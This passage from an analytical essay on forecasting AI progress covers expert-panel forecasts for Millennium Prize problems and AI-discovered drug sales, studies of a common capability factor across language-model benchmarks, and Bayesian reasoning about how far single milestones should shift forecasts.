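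Alexander's explanation is that people choose an interval that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever year it is. In the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved back three years. If he is right, the 2016 group did well partly because its usual guess of five to ten years happened to be about right.

Forecasts for mathematics were an exception because they moved sharply earlier. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal by 2066, and in 2022 they expected it by 2037. Even the 2022 forecast was about ten years too late. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054.

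### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel in 2025 to get more careful answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how 339 specialists in computer science, economics, industry and policy answer new questions each month. They see background information and written rules for deciding the outcome, and they explain their reasoning. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

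In its round from 18 August to 15 September 2025, the institute asked about both mathematics and medicine. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The table gives the experts' medians.

| Year | Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | Middle half of experts | AI-discovered drugs' share of recently approved drug sales |
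|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 1.6% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 5% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 25% |

The figures for mathematics are probabilities, while those for drugs are shares of revenue.

Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts about mathematics, so neither knowledge of AI nor skill at forecasting seems to have made much difference. Among members of the public whose past accuracy was known, Murphy and colleagues found a weak tendency for the more accurate to expect slower progress on this question.

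### How panellists used the olympiad medals

AI systems had won olympiad gold medals a month before the round began, and many panellists with high forecasts cited this as evidence that AI's mathematical ability was growing quickly and would keep growing. Other panellists argued that olympiad problems have little in common with Millennium problems. One mathematician pointed out that known techniques are enough to solve an olympiad problem, while someone can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it.

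The doubters had other arguments:

- Current models recombine patterns from their training data, and these problems need new concepts.
- Only one of the seven problems had fallen in the 25 years since the Clay Mathematics Institute offered the prizes.
- On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished problems, AI was still solving fewer than 10%.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came less than a year after the round closed, and the Riemann proof followed about two months later. General-purpose models played the main part in both, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI would first need a new architecture. What AI could do in 2025 was a poor guide to what it could do in 2026, much as Erdil had warned, although the mathematician was right that the olympiad is a different kind of challenge.

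This does not make the medals a reliable indicator by themselves. People had reasoned the same way from Deep Blue to drug research and from *Jeopardy!* to cancer care. Panellists with high forecasts gave a better reason, which was that mathematics has a clear structure and computers can check it. That applied equally to the olympiad and the Millennium problems, but it was no reason to expect equally fast progress in medicine.

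Many of them also relied on a remark by Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem and that the result would come within a year or a year and a half. The longer period ended in July 2026, and a solution appeared about two months later from a rival company.

One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel's research, said Hassabis's remark influenced him more than anything else. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave a 40% chance for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the experts' medians. He was unsure whether test results were a useful guide, and thought the hardest FrontierMath problems were closer than olympiad questions to the Millennium problems. So a panellist could be more optimistic than most without putting much weight on the medals.

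If the experts' 60% for 2040 is spread evenly over the period, it comes to about 6% a year. Events with a 6% chance sometimes happen, so one early success cannot prove that the forecast was unreasonable. Todd, who sat on the panel and gave 7% for the end of 2027, nevertheless calls his estimate "woefully off".

### How the question resolves

The experts may still get a good score for 2027. The institute will count a problem as solved only if there are credible reports from Clay that AI, or people with substantial AI help, found a solution. A majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that AI's part was original and important, and that the solution was unlikely to have been possible without it. If Clay has said nothing by the deadline, the answer is "no".

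Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute considers an award only after a peer-reviewed journal has published the solution and two more years have passed. Even if a journal had published OpenAI's proof the day it came out, the institute would not consider an award until September 2028. OpenAI has said it will not seek the prize. The only prize awarded so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after publication.

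Mayland had found the two-year rule and put his forecast for 2027 at 2%. Many other panellists with low forecasts also said the rule made the early dates almost impossible, however good AI became. Their low forecasts are therefore poor evidence of what they thought about AI.

The question could still resolve as yes by the end of 2027, because it requires only that Clay report a solution, which it could do before awarding a prize. If Clay does so, the experts' 10% forecast will score 0.81. If it doesn't, the same forecast will score 0.01, close to perfect, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. Forecasters would then score well for knowing the prize rules. The 2040 forecast is a better test of what the experts expected from AI, because a two-year wait matters much less over 15 years.

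### The drug forecasts

The drug question is about sales, which are several steps further from a laboratory result. Panellists estimated what share of the sales of newly approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered ones, counting drugs approved in the stated year or the year before. The first of the three years has not begun, so nobody can score these forecasts yet.

The definition will matter a great deal, because a drug counts only if it depended on AI in a way that would probably have been impossible without post-2022 capabilities. A strict reading excludes both zasocitinib and rentosertib, whose developers had chosen them by 2021. The institute's background notes gave an average of 10.5 years from the start of phase 1 to approval. At that rate, a drug discovered with the newer methods and first tested in people in 2023 would be approved in about 2033, so even the small shares forecast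 for 2027 and 2030 look high.

But the same notes treated the drugs in Jayatunga's count as AI-discovered, though chemists had presumably designed most of them with older methods. One panellist took this as a sign that the institute would apply a broad definition. If it does, a single drug could determine the 2027 result. The FDA approved 55 new drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024, so an average drug would account for about 1% of sales from two years' approvals. Zasocitinib alone might come close to the experts' 1.6% if the FDA approves it in March 2027.

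The panellists' arguments about drugs resembled those about mathematics. Optimists cited the high phase 1 success rate of AI-discovered drugs, as others had cited the olympiad medals. Doubters replied that the advantage had disappeared in phase 2. The limited trial data so far fits the doubters' view better.

The groups disagreed most about 2040. The median superforecaster expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of new drug sales, compared with 25% for experts and 15% for the public. Some forecasters who gave high estimates expected every drug company to use AI as a standard tool by then. In that case the share would mainly measure how widely chemists use AI, and it could approach 100% even if companies produced no more drugs than before and the drugs worked no better.

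The panel does not appear to have revised these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute first repeated a question in spring 2026, when it asked again about AI's overall effect on society. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts' average expectation for 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale of impact over nine months. A round in June and July 2026 covered health, but the published results concern deaths and life expectancy, not drug sales.

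### Test scores and the 2022 tournament

Forecasts of AI's test scores have mostly been too low. In mid-2025 the median expert on the panel expected AI to solve 75% of the main FrontierMath problems by the end of 2030. According to Todd, the best system reached 94% by September 2026.

In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so that score meant solving five.

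The institute had seen the same pattern in an earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on three tests, which covered competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and reading comprehension.

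Todd found that forecasts of AI's wider effects were more accurate. He and most other forecasters expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and none has appeared. The usual forecast for the share of work done with AI's help at the end of 2025 was 4%, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and has long argued that AGI could be near, though he lists his own errors. It is also easy to be right when forecasting no large change over a year or two, so these results are weak evidence of whether the same people would foresee a large change.

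### Why consequences are harder to forecast

Milestones in mathematics and on test sets depend mainly on what a few companies can build and choose to fund. The consequences of reaching them also depend on regulators, customers, factories and patients. Mayland compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, meaning that they improve faster than they are put to use. He was twice as optimistic as the median expert about a Millennium problem being solved by 2030, but expected driverless cars to provide only 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with the experts' 7.3%.

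Researchers have scored dozens of milestone forecasts, enough to find a consistent error and correct for it. Todd says he made this correction at the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved. But researchers have scored almost no forecasts of what AI milestones lead to in medicine, because the events are still years away. Levermore found no evidence on whether people who forecast the near future accurately are also accurate about the distant future.

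Predicting what a milestone will lead to requires a conditional forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes ordinary forecasts, such as who will win an election, from conditional ones, such as how a particular winner would change the chance of a stock market crash. He reports that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but treats their ability on conditional ones as not yet established.

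In 2026, the panel began asking conditional questions about health. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly and 1.65 million if it progresses slowly. Many panellists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would make much difference in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high. Only one of the two scenarios can happen, so nobody can directly check the predicted difference of 1.15 million deaths.

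## Whether systems good at one task are good at others

People who do well on one mental test usually do fairly well on others. Brooks argued in 2017 that nobody should expect the same of machines, and AlphaGo, which could only play Go, fits that view. General-purpose models may be different. Researchers can check this because they have tested hundreds of language models on the same sets of questions. If scores on one test predict scores on the rest, a record score on that test is also evidence about a model's other abilities.

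### Reducing many scores to one

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when they move together perfectly, 0 when they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 when they move in perfectly opposite directions. Seventeen tests produce 136 pairwise correlations, so researchers look for a single underlying score, or common factor, that accounts for as much of the pattern as possible.

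Suppose that three imaginary models take three tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Reading | Common score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 | −1.68 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 70 | 0.10 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 70 | 1.57 |

The correlation is 0.94 between mathematics and coding, 0.87 between mathematics and reading, and 0.65 between coding and reading. To get the common score, principal component analysis first puts the tests on the same scale. It subtracts each test's average from the scores and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. In mathematics the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 30, so the three models' scores become −1, 0 and 1. Each test now has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so the total variance is 3.

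The method then looks for the weighted sum of the tests that spreads the models out most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here that is

common score = 0.61 × mathematics + 0.57 × coding + 0.55 × reading

This score has a variance of 2.65, so it explains 2.65 / 3, or 88%, of the total variance. Most of the difference between the models is that C is better than B, and B is better than A. The other 12% comes from B being relatively good at reading, and A and C being relatively good at coding.

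The 88% is less impressive than it looks, because with only three models the common score always explains at least half. Real studies need many more models. Some use factor analysis, a related method that leaves out whatever is specific to each test, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

### Studies of language models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) borrowed their approach from research on human intelligence. They started with 3,862 models from a public website. Many were near copies of one another, so they removed those with similar names and the same size, which left 591. The study used 12 tests covering common sense, arithmetic, reading and academic knowledge.

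Language models' scores on different tasks were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a common factor explained 65.6% of the variance. For people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50 and the common factor explains 40–50%, so language models looked more uniform in their abilities than people do.

Part of that difference comes from the tests. One had 10,042 questions, far more than a person could reasonably answer, and long tests give steadier scores. The weakest correlation in the study, 0.35, was between two short sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test, which is hard to explain except by noise. The tests were also less varied than those psychologists give people. For example, none covered spatial reasoning. One factor did not fit the data well by itself, so Ilić and Gignac had to add a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

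Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got a similar result from 77 models that had not yet been trained as chatbots. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a dominant factor, using a larger sample. So did *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), though it had complete results for only 19 models.

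| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Not every study finds a single factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early study of 29 models that found three moderately correlated factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that such conflicts arise because nobody has yet assembled tests that cover all the abilities that matter for AI. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its own 75% figure partly as a criticism of the tests, many of which seem to measure the same thing. If ten tests all reward knowledge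 and careful reading, their scores will correlate, but that correlation is weak evidence about abilities that none of them covers.

### Models of different sizes and dates

The main objection to all these studies is that the models differ greatly in size and release date. Scores on almost any two tests of language models could correlate simply because larger and newer models do better on both. In the same way, shoe size correlates strongly with reading ability among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, because both increase with age.

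Scores on two tests can be strongly correlated across models from different years even if, within each year, the model that is better at one test is worse at the other. For example, if two models from 2023 score 20 and 30 on the first test and 30 and 20 on the second, and two from 2025 score 70 and 80 on the first and 80 and 70 on the second, the correlation across all four models is 0.92.

Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 tests and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different ones. The small gap could mean that one general ability matters for everything, or just that newer models are better at everything. Epoch AI acknowledges the second possibility, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

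Ilić and Gignac's results allow a rough correction for size. Their common factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. The average test had a correlation of 0.81 with the common factor, so its correlation with size should be about 0.81 × 0.54, or 0.44. If two tests have a correlation of r with each other and each has a correlation of s with size, the correlation that remains among models of equal size is

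(r − s²) / (1 − s²)

With r at 0.73 and s at 0.44, this gives 0.67, so differences in size account for little of the agreement. Differences in date may not account for much either, because half of the models had been on the website for under about five months. But the number of parameters is a poor measure of what went into a model, because it leaves out how much text the developers trained it on. Many of the 591 models were also modified versions of the same few originals.

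Ruan and colleagues used a better measure, the total computing that went into training. They grouped the models into 21 families, each made by one developer with much the same recipe at different sizes. Within a family, general capability S followed the amount of training computing C closely:

S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

The values of θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same amount of computing power. In each family, this line explained more than 90% of the variation in the common factor.

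When a developer trains a larger model by the same recipe, its scores on mathematics, reading and coding all go up, even though the developer has done no special work on any of them. That is close to what people mean by general capability, so the finding that size drives the common factor supports the objection less than it first appears to. Differences in date are a more serious problem, because developers also work on each skill separately from one year to the next.

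The same researchers tested their approach by making a prediction, which is less likely than a correlation to hold by chance. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they worked out how scores on simple tests relate to performance as an agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps. They then accurately predicted GPT-4's agent performance from its scores on the simple tests. The prediction covered only one step up in ability, and programming skill contributed most to it, so it does not show that every test predicts every other.

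### What remains without the common factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in test results that a single general ability would not explain. It used a more varied set of tests, all created since 2023, and the first principal component explained only about half the variance. That component gave positive weight to everything from science questions to coding and video games.

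The second component was much smaller and only borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks but poor at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The analyst could not see what linked these traits until a colleague pointed out that they described Claude, Anthropic's model. The five highest-scoring models all came from Anthropic and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

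Epoch AI distinguishes two possible explanations for why AI systems improve at many tasks together. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve them all at once. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers invest in them all. Test scores would look much the same in either case. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its Claude models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect, which is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports it, though such training might improve performance on other tasks too.

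For short-range forecasts, it hardly matters whether abilities improve together because they are deeply linked or because developers work on all of them at once. If developers have been improving everything and can afford to continue, next year's models will probably be better at most things either way. The reason matters a great deal for abilities that nobody is paying to improve, since those would improve only if the link is deep.

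### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single test can measure progress for long. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading tests often become too easy within two years of release, and that questions leak into training data. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the first problem by combining old and new tests on one scale. It included 39 tests when Epoch AI wrote about Claudiness.

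The index assumes that a model's expected score on a test depends on its capability C, the test's difficulty D, and a slope a, which is steeper for tests that separate similar models sharply:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If two tests have difficulties of 150 and 170 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on the easier test and 12% on the harder one. A model with a capability of 170 should score 88% and 50%. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit thousands of real scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on both benchmarks.

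The scores have no natural unit, so Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within a week, GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. If that relationship has held, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 amount to almost five doublings, or tasks nearly 30 times as long.

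Epoch AI says that in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the statistical model's assumptions determine the size of each step, as they do with IQ. An AI model's rank is therefore more trustworthy than the exact distance between two models. Developers can also train models to do well on popular tests, which raises their index scores more than their usefulness.

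### Where the best models are uneven

Comparing models from the same few months removes most of the effect of date. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the index by subject, using the scale from before Fable 5.2 came out. GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. It scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software scores was three times its overall lead. A common factor can clearly separate GPT-5 from Fable 5.2 and still be a poor guide to which of several models released around the same time will do a particular job better.

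Other testers found a similar weakness in GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology. It came first overall but was bad at software engineering. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in its biological capabilities from earlier models, and no step change.

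Correlations also don't measure how good a model is at each task, since two sets of scores can rise together perfectly while one stays far below the other. In METR's July 2025 comparison of fields, the best models had time horizons of roughly one to several hours in software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, although these were lengthening at a similar rate. Self-driving was improving more slowly than either.

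Some of these gaps close quickly, so a list of current weaknesses soon goes out of date, as Erdil warned. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.3% on part of an updated test of computer use. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched, according to R&D World. GPT-6 Astra later reached 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserved its reasoning between moves.

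Performance at ordinary work is harder to infer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

### Judging research proposals

Most tests in these studies have answers that a computer can check, so the common factor might be an ability to do well on checkable tasks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) looked at the ability to judge whether a piece of AI safety research is worth doing, which no program can score.

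An earlier Claude model wrote 135 research proposals. Ten safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The team selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident and had rated one proposal at least two points above the other. A model's score is how often it prefers the same proposal as the researcher, so random guessing would score 50%. Other researchers would have agreed with the choice an estimated 77% of the time.

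The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% at its maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The weakest model scored about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although they were among the best models at general agent tasks. Fable 5 was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when rating them one at a time.

With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test cannot rank models or detect a small improvement, though it could have detected a rise to the human level. Some of the models' errors had little to do with judgement. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, a factor the researchers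 had been told to ignore. On the 74 pairs that came from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

The researchers whose judgements TASTE uses as its standard agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and nobody carried out the research to find out who was right. TASTE therefore measures agreement with experienced researchers, which may differ from good judgement.

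Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a related skill on a larger scale, asking 12 leading models whether the methods in 1,099 machine-learning proposals were sound. The models approved weak proposals 74% of the time. Telling them to be stricter mostly made them reject good proposals instead. Together the two studies suggest that models' research judgement has not kept pace with their mathematics and coding, though both studies treat people's opinions as the right answers.

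### Records set by narrow and general-purpose systems

A general-purpose model's record on one test helps predict its other abilities, and the correlations between tests show roughly how much. Suppose a model scores two standard deviations above average on one test. Epoch AI found a correlation of 0.68 between tests in different categories, so the best guess for the model's score on a test in another category is 2 × 0.68, or 1.36 standard deviations above average, with a 95% range from about average to 2.8 above. The record-holder is very likely to be better than most models at the second task, but it may well not be the best.

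That calculation groups models of all dates together, so it is too optimistic about comparisons between current rivals. A leader's advantage can also vary greatly from task to task. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of simulated robotics, 25 points more than the next model in Anthropic's comparison, but led by less than one point on reading charts.

Nobody could measure a correlation between AlphaGo's Go rating and its reading or coding ability, because it had no scores for either. Epoch AI needs at least four test results before it gives a model an index score, and AlphaGo could not have attempted any of the tests. Its victory was evidence about the method used and the organisation that built it, whereas a record set by a general-purpose model is also evidence about what that model can do on other tasks.

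AlphaProof reached medal standard at the mathematics olympiad but could do nothing outside mathematics. The general-purpose models that reached gold a year later could also write software and summarise a legal contract, so people could test their other abilities the same day.

This advantage shrinks if a developer has trained a general-purpose model heavily for one test. As Chollet argued, enough practice can produce a high score without any wider ability. A forecaster learns more from a record score on a new kind of task, or from scores on several unrelated tests rising together, than from another record on a test that every company is trying to win.

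### From test scores to laboratories and clinics

The common-factor studies correlated written answers with other written answers or with computer tasks, and none included laboratory experiments or clinical trials. Their results give good reason to expect that a model with a higher index score will know more biology and write better analysis code, but they don't show how much more often its drugs would work.

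A model could score 100% on every biology examination and still choose a drug target that has no effect on the disease. Exam questions about a protein's function have known answers, which a model can learn from published research. When a company tests whether blocking that protein helps patients, nobody knows the answer yet, and the relevant facts may not be in any text.

Researchers could in principle extend the correlations to medicine by comparing models' index scores with the success rates of their drugs in phase 2 trials. This would require several models, each responsible for enough drugs to calculate a success rate. But rentosertib took more than five years to get from the choice of a target to its first phase 2 results, while the leading general-purpose models are replaced within months. Developers will therefore have stopped selling today's models by the time anyone knows how well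 those models choose drugs.

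## How far one milestone should move a forecast

For years there will be too few AI-designed drugs for meaningful statistics, so forecasters have to work with single results, such as a champion losing at Go. Bayes' rule shows how much one result should change a forecast. Applying it requires estimates of how likely the milestone was if the wider gain is coming and how likely it was if the gain is not coming, which people rarely state.

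### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let W mean that the wider gain will arrive by a stated date, N that it will not, and M that the milestone has happened. P(M|W) is the probability of the milestone given that the gain is coming. There are two ways to work out the probability that W and M are both true, and they must agree:

P(M) × P(W|M) = P(W) × P(M|W)

The same equation holds with N in place of W. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(M), which is hard to estimate, and leaves

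P(W|M) / P(N|M) = [P(W) / P(N)] × [P(M|W) / P(M|N)]

The left side is the odds of the wider gain after the milestone. On the right, the first bracket is the odds before the milestone, and the second is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a forecaster gives a gain in wider capability a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the milestone had a 90% chance of happening if the gain is coming and a 60% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the new odds are 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6, which is a probability of about 14%.

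Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, the gain is coming in 100, and the milestone occurs in 90 of those. The milestone also occurs in 540 of the 900 worlds where the gain is not coming. That makes 630 worlds with the milestone, and the gain comes in 90 of them, or 14%.

If the milestone had not been reached, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.4, and the forecast would have fallen from 10% to 2.7%. A failure is more informative than a success when people expect the success.

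| Probability of the milestone if the gain is coming | If it is not | Likelihood ratio | A 10% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 10 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 53% |

How far a milestone should move a forecast depends only on the ratio between its probability if the forecast is true and its probability if the forecast is false. Even a very surprising milestone should move the forecast little if it was about as unlikely in both cases. AlphaGo won ten years before some experts expected, but that alone does not make its win informative about medicine. A program seems likely to have beaten Lee Sedol even in a world where AI does little for drug development, because Go has exact rules and automatic scoring and drug trials have neither, so the ratio is close to 1. It should be higher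 for a problem such as proving theorems in Lean, which also has exact rules and automatic scoring.

The usual mistake is to notice that a milestone fits a story about rapid progress and never ask how well it fits the alternative. Writing down how probable the milestone would be in each case makes this mistake less likely, even though nobody can measure these probabilities directly and sensible people will choose different ones.

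### How little one case fixes

Forecasters could avoid some guesswork by counting how often past milestones led to wider gains, but a count based on only one case is nearly useless.

A forecaster who has no idea how often game-playing milestones lead to scientific breakthroughs might start with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The forecaster then sees one case, AlphaGo followed by AlphaFold 2, and counts it as a success. A success is four times as likely if the rate is 0.8 as it is if the rate is 0.2, so 0.8 now gets four times the weight. With each rate weighted in proportion to its size, the probability that the true rate is below any value p is p².

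After one success in one trial, the 95% interval for the true rate p runs from about 16% to 99%. The interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, so its limits are where p² = 0.025 and p² = 0.975. Adding one failure, such as Watson's in cancer care, changes the interval to 9–91%. Even ten successes in ten trials would leave a range from 72% to almost 100%.

Lags are no better. The simplest model of waiting assumes the event has the same chance of happening each year, which makes waiting times exponential. If the average wait is m years, the probability of waiting longer than t years is e^(−t/m).

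AlphaFold 2's result came 4.7 years after the Go match. That single observation is compatible with any average wait between 1.3 and 186 years. If the average were 1.3 years, a wait of 4.7 years or more would happen 2.5% of the time, and if it were 186 years, a wait of 4.7 years or less would happen equally often. Ten waits averaging 4.7 years would narrow the range to between 2.8 and 9.8 years, which a planner could use.

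### Problems with base rates

More cases help only if someone collects them fairly, and the first difficulty is deciding which cases to group together. Of seven predicted uses of famous AI demonstrations, from photo search to cancer advice, three arrived within three years, a base rate of 43%. The rate was 100% for the three uses with automatic scoring and 0% for the other four. A forecaster can therefore get almost any answer by choosing the reference class. It helps to choose several classes before looking up the outcomes, and to report how much their base rates differ.

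Some questions may have no suitable reference class. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes this argument about forecasts of human extinction. The objection also applies to the arrival of AGI, which has never happened. It is weaker for the step from a demonstration to a product, which companies have attempted many times.

People also remember milestones better when they led to later advances. AlphaGo is often mentioned because AlphaFold followed it, while few people now mention the poker program Libratus. Forecasters can correct for this by taking their list of milestones from a source written before anyone knew the outcomes, such as a newspaper's front pages from 2011 to 2020, and following up every AI result reported there, as medical researchers did with the 101 promising laboratory findings.

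Choosing the target after the fact can make a worthless prediction look good. Suppose a milestone might lead to any of ten advances, and each has an independent 10% chance of arriving within five years for reasons unrelated to the milestone. The chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and someone will then say that the milestone foreshadowed it. Hassabis's filmed remark about protein shapes avoids this problem because he named the target in 2016, but a proper test also needs a date, which he didn't give.

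Averaging only the finished cases makes the lag look too short, because it leaves out slow cases that haven't finished. Photo search, AI weather forecasts, breast screening and driverless taxis took an average of 6.7 years to reach routine use. Watson still has no lasting use in medicine after 15.8 years, and poker programs have no documented use after 9.9 years. If waiting times are exponential, the right estimate is the total time waited in all six cases divided by the number that have finished. This gives 52.6 / 4, or about 13 years, nearly double the first figure. Even this estimate assumes that the two unfinished cases will eventually finish.

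Some milestones share a cause, so they are not independent evidence. The two olympiad gold medals of July 2025, from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are an example. If each result had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and they were independent, together they would move a 10% forecast to 20%. But the companies used similar methods on the same problems. Once one had succeeded, the other's success might have had a probability of 0.9 if the wider gain was coming and 0.85 if it was not. The first medal would then move the forecast from 10% to 14%, and the second only from 14% to 15%. The probabilities for each new milestone should take the earlier ones as given.

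Famous problems attract more effort than most, so they are a poor sample of problems in general. OpenAI put about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and few engineering questions will get that much effort. Sarma and colleagues, in their report for the research organisation RAND, describe the same effect in testing. Meta entered a public chatbot ranking with a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed substantially from the one it released. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasts can also attract effort. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips, then became a schedule that chip companies felt they had to meet.

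Effort aimed at a particular milestone raises the probability of reaching it even if no wider gain is coming, so the likelihood ratio falls. Adjusting for staff and hardware, as Brundage did for AlphaGo, partly corrects for this. It is better to test the same system on similar problems that nobody was trying to solve.

### Forecasting with almost no cases

AGI is the extreme example of too few cases, because there are no past successes. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to forecast it anyway. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who has since heard only how much work and computing went into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI. He then asked what that person should believe about when AGI will arrive.

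The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

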